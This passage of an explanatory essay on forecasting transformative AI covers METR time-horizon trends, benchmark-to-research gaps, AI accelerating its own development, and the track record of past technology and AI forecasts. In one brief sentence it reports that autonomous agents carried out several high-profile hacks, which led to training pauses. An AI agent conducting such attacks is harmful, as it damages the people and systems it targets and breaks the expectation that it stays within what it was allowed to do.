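Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The other number, *β*, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from both:

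80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

In a review of its own modelling, METR (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes and the model's 80% horizon at only a little over an hour. These two figures correspond to a *β* of about 0.6. The curve is shallow because the model sometimes fails very short tasks and sometimes succeeds at very long ones.

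A twelve-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI can work alone, as people often assume. The AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. Not every task of that length has an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

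### From twelve hours to a work-year

METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and found that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. A forecaster has to choose which period to extrapolate, and the faster growth has a shorter record behind it.

Suppose that the target is a work-year of 2,000 hours. Starting from 12 hours, the number of doublings needed is:

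log₂(2,000 / 12) ≈ 7.4

The table shows when the horizon would reach this and two other targets if it kept doubling at a constant rate from February 2026. A doubling time of four months is close to the 131-day figure, and seven months is the long-run trend. The last row starts from an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours.

| Target | Doublings | 89 days each | Four months each | Seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
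| Work-month (167 hours), 50% success | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 7.4 | November 2027 | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours), 80% success | 10.7 | September 2028 | August 2029 | May 2032 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds between ten months and two years. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon. Even 80% is too low for much real work. METR (2026) says that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that the task suite is too small to measure horizons at 99%.

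None of the rows gives a date for transformative AI, because nobody knows which horizon would be enough. All the tasks in the suite are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. METR gives the example of an AI with a three-year horizon, which might be able to do a three-year project with the feedback a manager would normally give, or might need no manager at all. The suite contains no tasks with repeated human feedback, so nobody can tell from the results which is true.

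The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, so if each doubling takes four months, AI would reach a given horizon on screen-based work more than two years after it did in software. A transformative system might need to do both kinds of work.

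### How reliable the trend is

METR's task suite no longer measures the best models well. It contains no tasks longer than 30 hours. METR has timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and has estimated the lengths of the other 26. When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, its horizon depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond them. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

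Small changes to the tasks or the fitted curve can have large effects on the estimates. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of them. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about fifteen months at four months per doubling.

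The doubling time is more robust than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times and including failed human attempts. Horizons moved by as much as a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time always moved by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. Errors that grow with the length of the task are more serious. For instance, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a similar worry about the estimated task lengths, which could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

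Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Some of the rapid growth after 2023 came from crossing this easier range, but not all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a time horizon of an hour in early 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours about a year later. Those 3.6 doublings were all in the harder range and took about 100 days each.

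Forecasters who extended the trend have recently underestimated progress. In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March, after Opus 4.6, she thought that much too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar underestimate for tasks that a model must answer without writing out its reasoning. Its authors had expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028, but in September 2026 they estimated GPT-6 Astra's at about 15 to 40 minutes.

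On November 20, 2026, METR published results from a new suite of tasks that take people far longer and have less clear-cut answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that abilities useful for AI research are still growing quickly but are getting harder to measure. AI did much worse on tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

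This pattern fits how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever worked, so there must be a quick and reliable way to check the answer. The research group Epoch AI found that progress on three measures has been faster since reasoning models arrived. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. If transformative AI needs good judgement about what to work on, the horizon for checkable tasks could pass a work-year well before such AI arrives.

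### The gap between benchmarks and real research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents succeeded at its own researchers' tasks. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

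Naam thinks benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research, and calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes a generous adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. By these figures, benchmark estimates are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. METR expected some gap of this kind because the people who set its task times started each task without background knowledge, and a company's own researchers would be faster.

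A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a constant gap would delay a given real-world horizon by 20 months at four months per doubling, and by almost three years at seven months. But Naam thinks the gap is growing. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted.

Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's own percentages gives a rough check, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges:

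| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

On this reading, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam's conclusion therefore depends a good deal on the choice of the 80% horizon. The 80% figures are also less reliable, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those it was fitted to. Researchers may be giving agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress in both horizons.

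The 80% horizon matters more for some kinds of work than for others. An agent that fails half the time can be very useful if a researcher can spot the failures quickly. But TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. In that case, low reliability means people have to keep checking and correcting the work, which limits how fast the research can go.

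### When AI speeds up its own development

Forecasters who extend a straight trend line assume that whatever drove past progress will keep growing at the same rate. If AI does a growing share of AI research, progress in AI adds to the research effort. Whether this leads to runaway growth depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

Let software efficiency mean how much an AI company gets out of a given set of chips, and let research input mean all the research done so far. Call *r* the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research per month. With *r* = 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work at twice the speed, so it takes just as long as the last. In general:

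time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if it is below 1, each takes longer. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Five doublings then take two and a half years if *r* is 1, about 17 months if it is 2, and more than 15 years if it is 0.5.

Nobody has a reliable value of *r* for the leading AI companies. They added researchers and chips at the same time, so it's hard to tell which produced the gains. Chips matter because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. If AI produced ideas ten times as fast but the experiments took as long as before, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

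The same applies to any part of the work that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose AI makes half of all research work twelve times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. Overall speed then rises by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8. METR's investigation of Anthropic found a gap of about this size. The Indian Express reports that staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while benchmark scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. The 12 comes from informal polls and interviews, and people may well overrate their own productivity, but even if the figure is correct, the overall speed-up could be much smaller.

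The AI Futures Project combines these effects in a simulation called the AI Futures Model, which uses the time-horizon trend to estimate when AI will automate coding. In the simulation, automated coding then speeds up experiments, but chips limit by how much. The model also tracks how good AI becomes at choosing which experiments to run. Better software brings the next improvements sooner unless they have become too hard to find.

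The model's forecast depends heavily on a parameter that sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. One argument for expecting doublings to get easier is that an AI that could do anything a person can do would succeed at tasks of any length. Its time horizon would be infinite, which a constant doubling time never reaches. But there is little data on how fast doubling times should shrink. According to METR, changing this parameter alone moves the model's date for the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

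Suppose the horizon is 12 hours in February 2026 and first doubles in four months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches a work-year in November 2027 and becomes infinite in mid-2029. If each takes 10% more time, it reaches a work-year only in mid-2029. The first few doublings look much the same in both cases, so the data so far can't easily rule out either one.

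The project's 2027 forecast therefore rests on more than METR's chart, since METR's findings at Anthropic also shaped it.

### Evidence that the feedback has begun

METR's 95% confidence interval for the speed-up at Anthropic is 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused more than half of the increase, as METR judged, then AI added more than 45% to the old pace. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Outsiders can't check this because, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks.

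METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

OpenAI found indirect evidence of a similar effect when it asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, agents raise output per person by a factor of 100/60, or about 1.7. The median answer for computing power was 30%, which implies a factor of about 1.4. Both calculations assume that output is proportional to headcount or computing power. If the last people or chips added to a team contribute less than average, the true effect is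 smaller.

Anthropic's faster progress has other possible explanations. Naam thinks much of it came from catching up with competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training computation, because companies also spend money on experiments, data and running agents. But it makes the share due to AI less certain. That share is also less certain because the case for a lasting acceleration relies on unreleased models. As thezvi notes, Anthropic's public models alone could be seen as showing a single jump and otherwise steady progress.

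Even if METR is right about the cause, a pace of 1.9 does not show that *r* is above 1. A useful tool can speed up research once without causing any further acceleration. With compounding, the pace would keep rising because each generation of AI would help to build the next. Anthropic's own estimates rose from at least 1.5 in one model's documentation to about 1.7 in another's, before METR arrived at 1.9. But the last increase came from including additional internal models in the data, so these figures don't show that the pace itself is rising. Evidence that AI was causing the pace to rise would make the early dates from the AI Futures Model much more convincing.

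### What could break the trends

All these models assume that something will keep growing, and each kind of growth uses up a resource. Money is the easiest to check. At list prices, OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of use each used $11,000 worth of agents a day in September 2026 and $23,000 a day in October. The median researcher's $2,400 a day comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days. If the 90th percentile figure doubled every month for another year, it would exceed $90 million a day per researcher. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price, but use has to stop doubling at this rate long before the year is over.

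Reinforcement learning may have given companies a temporary boost. If it takes up 1% of a company's training computation, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes up half, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth in time horizons, which it recently puts at about tenfold a year, will slow in 2026 or 2027. Even with this slowdown, it gives a median of three years to AGI.

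The supply of chips and electric power takes longer to increase than budgets do. Companies could expand AI training quickly at first by taking over chip production that had served other customers. Once they use most of the supply, further growth depends on new factories, data centers and power plants, which take years to build. A feedback loop in software could continue for a while on existing chips, but only if progress doesn't depend on ever larger experiments.

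A shortage of training data could slow progress on some abilities more than others. People write only a little each year compared with what already exists, so companies can't keep multiplying the human text they train models on. In programming and mathematics, a model can generate its own practice problems and check its answers. It can't do that for running a business or leading a long research project, where results take months to appear and each attempt is expensive.

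Governments and companies can also slow progress deliberately. AI companies paused some of their training in 2026, after a year in which autonomous agents carried out several high-profile hacks. OpenAI's researchers also shifted more of their effort to safety, and their documented work on it rose 77% between January and September, with faster growth after the Hugging Face incident in July. The trend lines contain few such interruptions because nobody was stopping training over safety for most of the years they cover.

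A two-week pause in all progress would delay every date in the table of work-months and work-years by only two weeks. Regular pauses would cause much longer delays. If companies stopped for one month in every four, a four-month doubling would take more than five months, and the 50% horizon would reach a work-year in May 2029 instead of July 2028. The delay would be smaller if chip makers kept producing during the pauses and companies then used the extra chips to catch up.

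Pauses also make the trend harder for outsiders to see. METR's chart covers public models, and Anthropic trained at least three models between July and October 2026 that it hadn't released when METR reported on them. If companies hold back their strongest systems for safety reasons, the public chart could flatten while their internal AI keeps improving.

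## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of transformative AI, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. But researchers can score forecasts about technology in general and about smaller steps in AI. The general technology forecasts looked ten to thirty years ahead, as many AI timelines do, but few concerned AI. Most of the AI forecasts that have resolved looked only one to four years ahead.

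### Long-range technology forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that left the expert wondering what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

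Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than that, writing that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) considers a milder reading of this remark but rejects it because the book also has a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener would have bet on some of those at five to one, which implies a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the original 100 were even more likely.

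Many of the misses came from expecting too much change. The judges gave their worst ratings to the forecasts of human hibernation and of mining with nuclear explosives. Kay (1998) argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone extrapolating from past trends in 1966 would have expected far more progress in materials, transport and medicine than occurred, and too little only in electronics. Albright found a similar split. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50% in any other field. He credits the steady fall in the cost of computing, which kept making new uses worthwhile.

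That slightly supports models that extrapolate computing power. But the computing forecasts the judges rated best were for developments such as widespread business use of computers, which is far short of a machine that can do any job.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) checked a larger set for Open Philanthropy. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and were made at least ten years ahead. Mullins could determine the outcome of 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years. Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, forecasts from models 38%, and forecasts from expert judgement 16%. Kahn and Wiener got 12 out of 32 right.

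Almost all of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single RAND study of 1964, so their 16% score may reflect that study more than expert judgement in general. This makes the gap between 48% and 16% a weaker reason to trust trend lines over surveys than it appears. In an earlier review that Mullins worked on, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen at some point, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. If that holds for AI, surveys of researchers are better evidence that HLMI will arrive than of when it will.

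Both reviews found that events came earlier than predicted about as often as they came later. In Mullins's review, this comparison covers only the 236 forecasts whose events eventually happened. It leaves out another 187, some of which were figures for a particular year, while others concerned things that still don't exist. The latter are the clearest cases of forecasting something too early, so the comparison understates how often forecasters expected events too soon.

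### What these scores are worth

Judges have to decide what a forecast meant before they can decide whether it came true. One of the 1964 forecasts was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Another forecast was of "wide access" to a central store of data. When that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. Albright's judges disagreed most about forecasts like these.

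A success rate also means little unless the forecasters said how sure they were. Being right half the time is a bad result for someone who was 90% sure, but it is what to expect from someone who was 50% sure. The difficulty of the forecasts matters too, since anyone can build a good record by predicting that the world's population will grow. Mullins tried to allow for difficulty by calculating that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, and concluded that every method beats guessing. But expert forecasts succeeded only 17% of the time in that comparison, and the statistical test could only show whether a method was worse than guessing, not whether it was better. Muehlhauser also doesn't find the 21% baseline convincing.

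The old forecasts that people still quote are not a fair sample. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a 1903 *New York Times* article that put flying machines one to ten million years away. The Wright brothers flew about two months later. A sceptic can answer with Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. People remember both forecasts because they were so wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often forecasts are too late or too early.

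Mullins reduced this problem by taking as many forecasts as possible from each document. But Open Philanthropy had chosen the documents partly for their rigor, and Mullins left out 43% of the usable forecasts for lack of time or information to check them. Forecasters who grade themselves introduce a different bias. The futurist Ray Kurzweil counted 78% of his own predictions as right and 3% as wrong. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made his predictions easier to check. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he plans to grade the unedited list every year until 2050 (Brooks 2019, *Predictions scorecard*).

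Muehlhauser found no large study of varied long-range forecasts that avoids these problems. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies come closest, but most questions in the study that identified superforecasters ran for one to six months, and the "long-term" results in his earlier study mostly covered three to five years. So there is little good evidence on how well anyone can forecast twenty years ahead.

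### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

The first AI researchers expected progress too soon. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, suggested that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined this and four other well-known predictions, including Kurzweil's, and concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that their judgement about AI dates was poor.

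Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that the most common forecast was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which gives some support to the joke that it is always twenty years away. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like old predictions that had already failed.

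Armstrong and Sotala's claim about non-experts was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced it to the way they had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed. Without that result, the data no longer show that AI researchers know no more than the public, though this doesn't mean the researchers were accurate.

The collection also overrepresents early dates, because people who publish a date for human-level AI tend to be those who expect it soon. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980, and most of them thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have counted the whole survey as one prediction. If they had counted each respondent separately, the early record would look much less like a series of failed twenty-year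 forecasts.

Repeating "twenty years" is not always a sign of bad reasoning, either. Someone who believes in a constant hazard rate of about 3.4% a year should give a median twenty years away every time anyone asks. If that belief had been correct since 1960, the chance of reaching 2020 without human-level AI would have been:

0.5³ = 0.125

One in eight is unlikely enough to count against the belief, but not to refute it.

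Recent forecasts no longer fit the joke that AI is always twenty years away, which would require the median date to move one year later each year. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median wait for HLMI instead shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 at the end of 2024. Eighteen years is inside Armstrong and Sotala's cluster, but the researchers' estimates were falling through that range rather than staying in it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's date for general AI moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, which cut the wait from 28 years to ten. These quick changes could mean that forecasters are learning from AI's progress or that their earlier estimates had very little basis.

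### Scored forecasts of AI since 2021

Forecasters badly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, a set of competition problems for high-school students. In August 2021, when the best system solved about 7% of the problems, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley ran a contest to forecast the best score by June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13%, but the actual score was 50%.

The following year, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that have resolved so far. They include four on AI benchmarks, and participants gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

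| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results clearly weren't independent, because they all resulted from language models improving faster than expected. If they count as a single surprise, the AI experts' average probability was about 2.5 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent would raise that ratio to about 65. A ratio of 2.5 favors the experts, but not by enough to settle who is right about 2040.

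The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were at least thirty times the actual amount. They expected too little from AI, which companies were improving mainly with computers and data, and too much from technologies that need expensive physical plants.

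Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even the participants' median forecasts did not clearly beat it. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Accuracy also had no clear relation to participants' beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the views of the best short-range forecasters cannot settle how large that risk is.

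People who follow AI closely have done better. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 of its readers and followers around the start of 2025 to forecast the end of that year. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
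| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were close, with some too high and others too low. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, but that may be partly because the benchmark is flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59% of those 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A score of 88% may therefore have been nearly out of reach for a model that solved the problems honestly.

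Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the next year's benchmarks slightly more accurately than those who expected it by 2030, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence for either view of when HLMI will come.

### From surprise to surprise in 2026

When LEAP's eighth round began on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% time horizon of any AI was about 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what it would be by the end of the year, and the median forecast was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress the panel expected in eight months had appeared in under three weeks, partly because METR had only just measured a model that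 already existed.

In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The biggest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

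Todd includes forecasts he got wrong. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was faster progress than most of the panel expected, but AI was at 94% by September 2026. He forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, for the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027.

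He gives two main reasons for these errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he wrongly expected it to slow partway back to the older trend. He also underestimated gains at low scores. When steady progress means doubling a score, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but it looks tiny on a chart. Both mistakes lead people to forecast too little progress when a benchmark is new and AI does badly on it. They matter less once scores are high, so the record of underestimates may partly reflect how often researchers introduce new, very hard tests.

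Todd advises assuming that what company leaders expect in six months will take six to 18 months. Observer (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2026 that AI might be six to 12 months from doing most software engineering from start to finish. Todd's rule would stretch that forecast to between July 2026 and January 2029. The rule is a useful warning against taking such statements literally, but it gives a range so wide that it is unlikely to be wrong.

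### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known recent forecast of very fast progress. It describes AI agents that speed up AI research until AI systems surpass people in 2027. In a February 2026 self-assessment reported by Observer, its authors estimated that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario and moved their expected date for AGI to between 2029 and 2032.

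The arithmetic roughly matches the early end of that range. The scenario covers about 33 months, from publication to the end of 2027. At two-thirds of the pace, the same progress would take 49 months, until about May 2029. Later in 2026 the estimate rose, and Todd puts progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the scenario would be complete between spring 2028 and spring 2029. The AI Futures Project has since gone further, returning its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 because of METR's report on Anthropic.

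Even this scenario underestimated how fast AI companies' earnings would grow. It had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

Progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace makes *AI 2027* one of the more accurate forecasts of 2025, as Todd says. But the first part of the scenario was easier to get right. Its accuracy about the agents of 2025 and 2026 does not test its most dramatic claims, which concern what happens once AI does most AI research. The forecasters also graded themselves and had to judge how much weight to give each prediction. *AI 2027* presented its scenario as a likely course of events, and the forecasters' median was later, so being somewhat fast is less of a failure than it would be for a median forecast.

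### Do underestimates of benchmarks carry over to effects?

Someone could argue that forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks will also predict transformative AI too late. Their mistake was to expect progress to slow down, and many late forecasts for transformative AI rest on the same expectation. They have also underestimated some of AI's effects outside the laboratory. Todd reports that most LEAP forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

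The opposing argument is that expectations of a slow transformation were never based mainly on benchmarks. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and expects AGI to take decades, disagrees with *AI 2027* mostly about how much can be inferred from benchmark scores, according to Epoch AI. Fast progress on benchmarks doesn't prove him wrong, because even the problems in RE-Bench are much tidier than those in real AI research. Forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now were right. Kay points out that the automated grocery stores on the Hudson Institute's list became technically possible, but people didn't want them.

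Revenue is the strongest evidence against a slow transformation, because it measures what customers find useful enough to pay for, which test scores do not. But $100 billion is only about a thousandth of world output, and it would have to grow a hundredfold to reach a tenth. That would take about three years if revenue keeps growing 4.8 times a year, as it did in 2025, and almost seven if it merely doubles each year. The same figures are therefore compatible with both a fast and a slow transformation until it is clear whether growth holds up.

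The benchmark record is a good reason to expect AI capabilities earlier than most forecasters did in 2022 or 2024. How much earlier to expect transformative AI depends on what else the transformation requires. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to be capable enough in 2040 and to transform the economy 15 years later, in 2055. If they now expect the capability in 2030, the transformation moves to 2045, provided the 15-year lag stays the same. The lag could shrink if AI helps with its own deployment. It could also grow if the transformation depends on power plants and new laws that will take until 2055 regardless of AI progress.

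Forecasts of that wait have hardly been tested. The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. They cover the share of people in rich countries who are in the labor force and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists by then. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

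## Base rates from past inventions and discoveries

Since long-range forecasts have such a thin track record, a forecaster might prefer to start from how often people reached comparable goals in the past. The most detailed attempt to do this for AI is Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference. Once a year this person hears how much effort is going into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what chance of AGI in the coming years this person, knowing only this, could reasonably assign. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

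### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest answer uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If you have seen the sun rise on each of *N* days and know nothing else about the universe, Laplace put the chance that it rises tomorrow at (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without.

For AGI, each year without it counts as a failed trial. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). By the end of 2025 there had been 70 failed years, so the chance for the next year was 1/72. The chance of failing in all of the next ten years is:

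71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

That leaves a 12% chance of AGI within ten years. Davidson did the same calculation from 2020 and got 20% by 2036.

These figures are too high because the rule starts from an absurd assumption. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. Seventy failures lower the estimate a lot, but it is still higher than a sensible starting point would make it. The estimate also depends on how long a trial lasts. If trials are monthly instead of yearly, the chance of AGI in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%.

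### Choosing a first-trial probability

Davidson keeps Laplace's way of learning from failure but replaces the 1/2 with a lower first-trial probability, 1/*N*. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is:

1/(*N* + *n*)

With *N* = 2 this is Laplace's rule. Davidson's preferred value is 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of AGI within the first century of research and 50% within about three centuries. After 70 failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/370. For the next ten years:

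1 − (369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379) = 1 − 369/379 ≈ 2.6%

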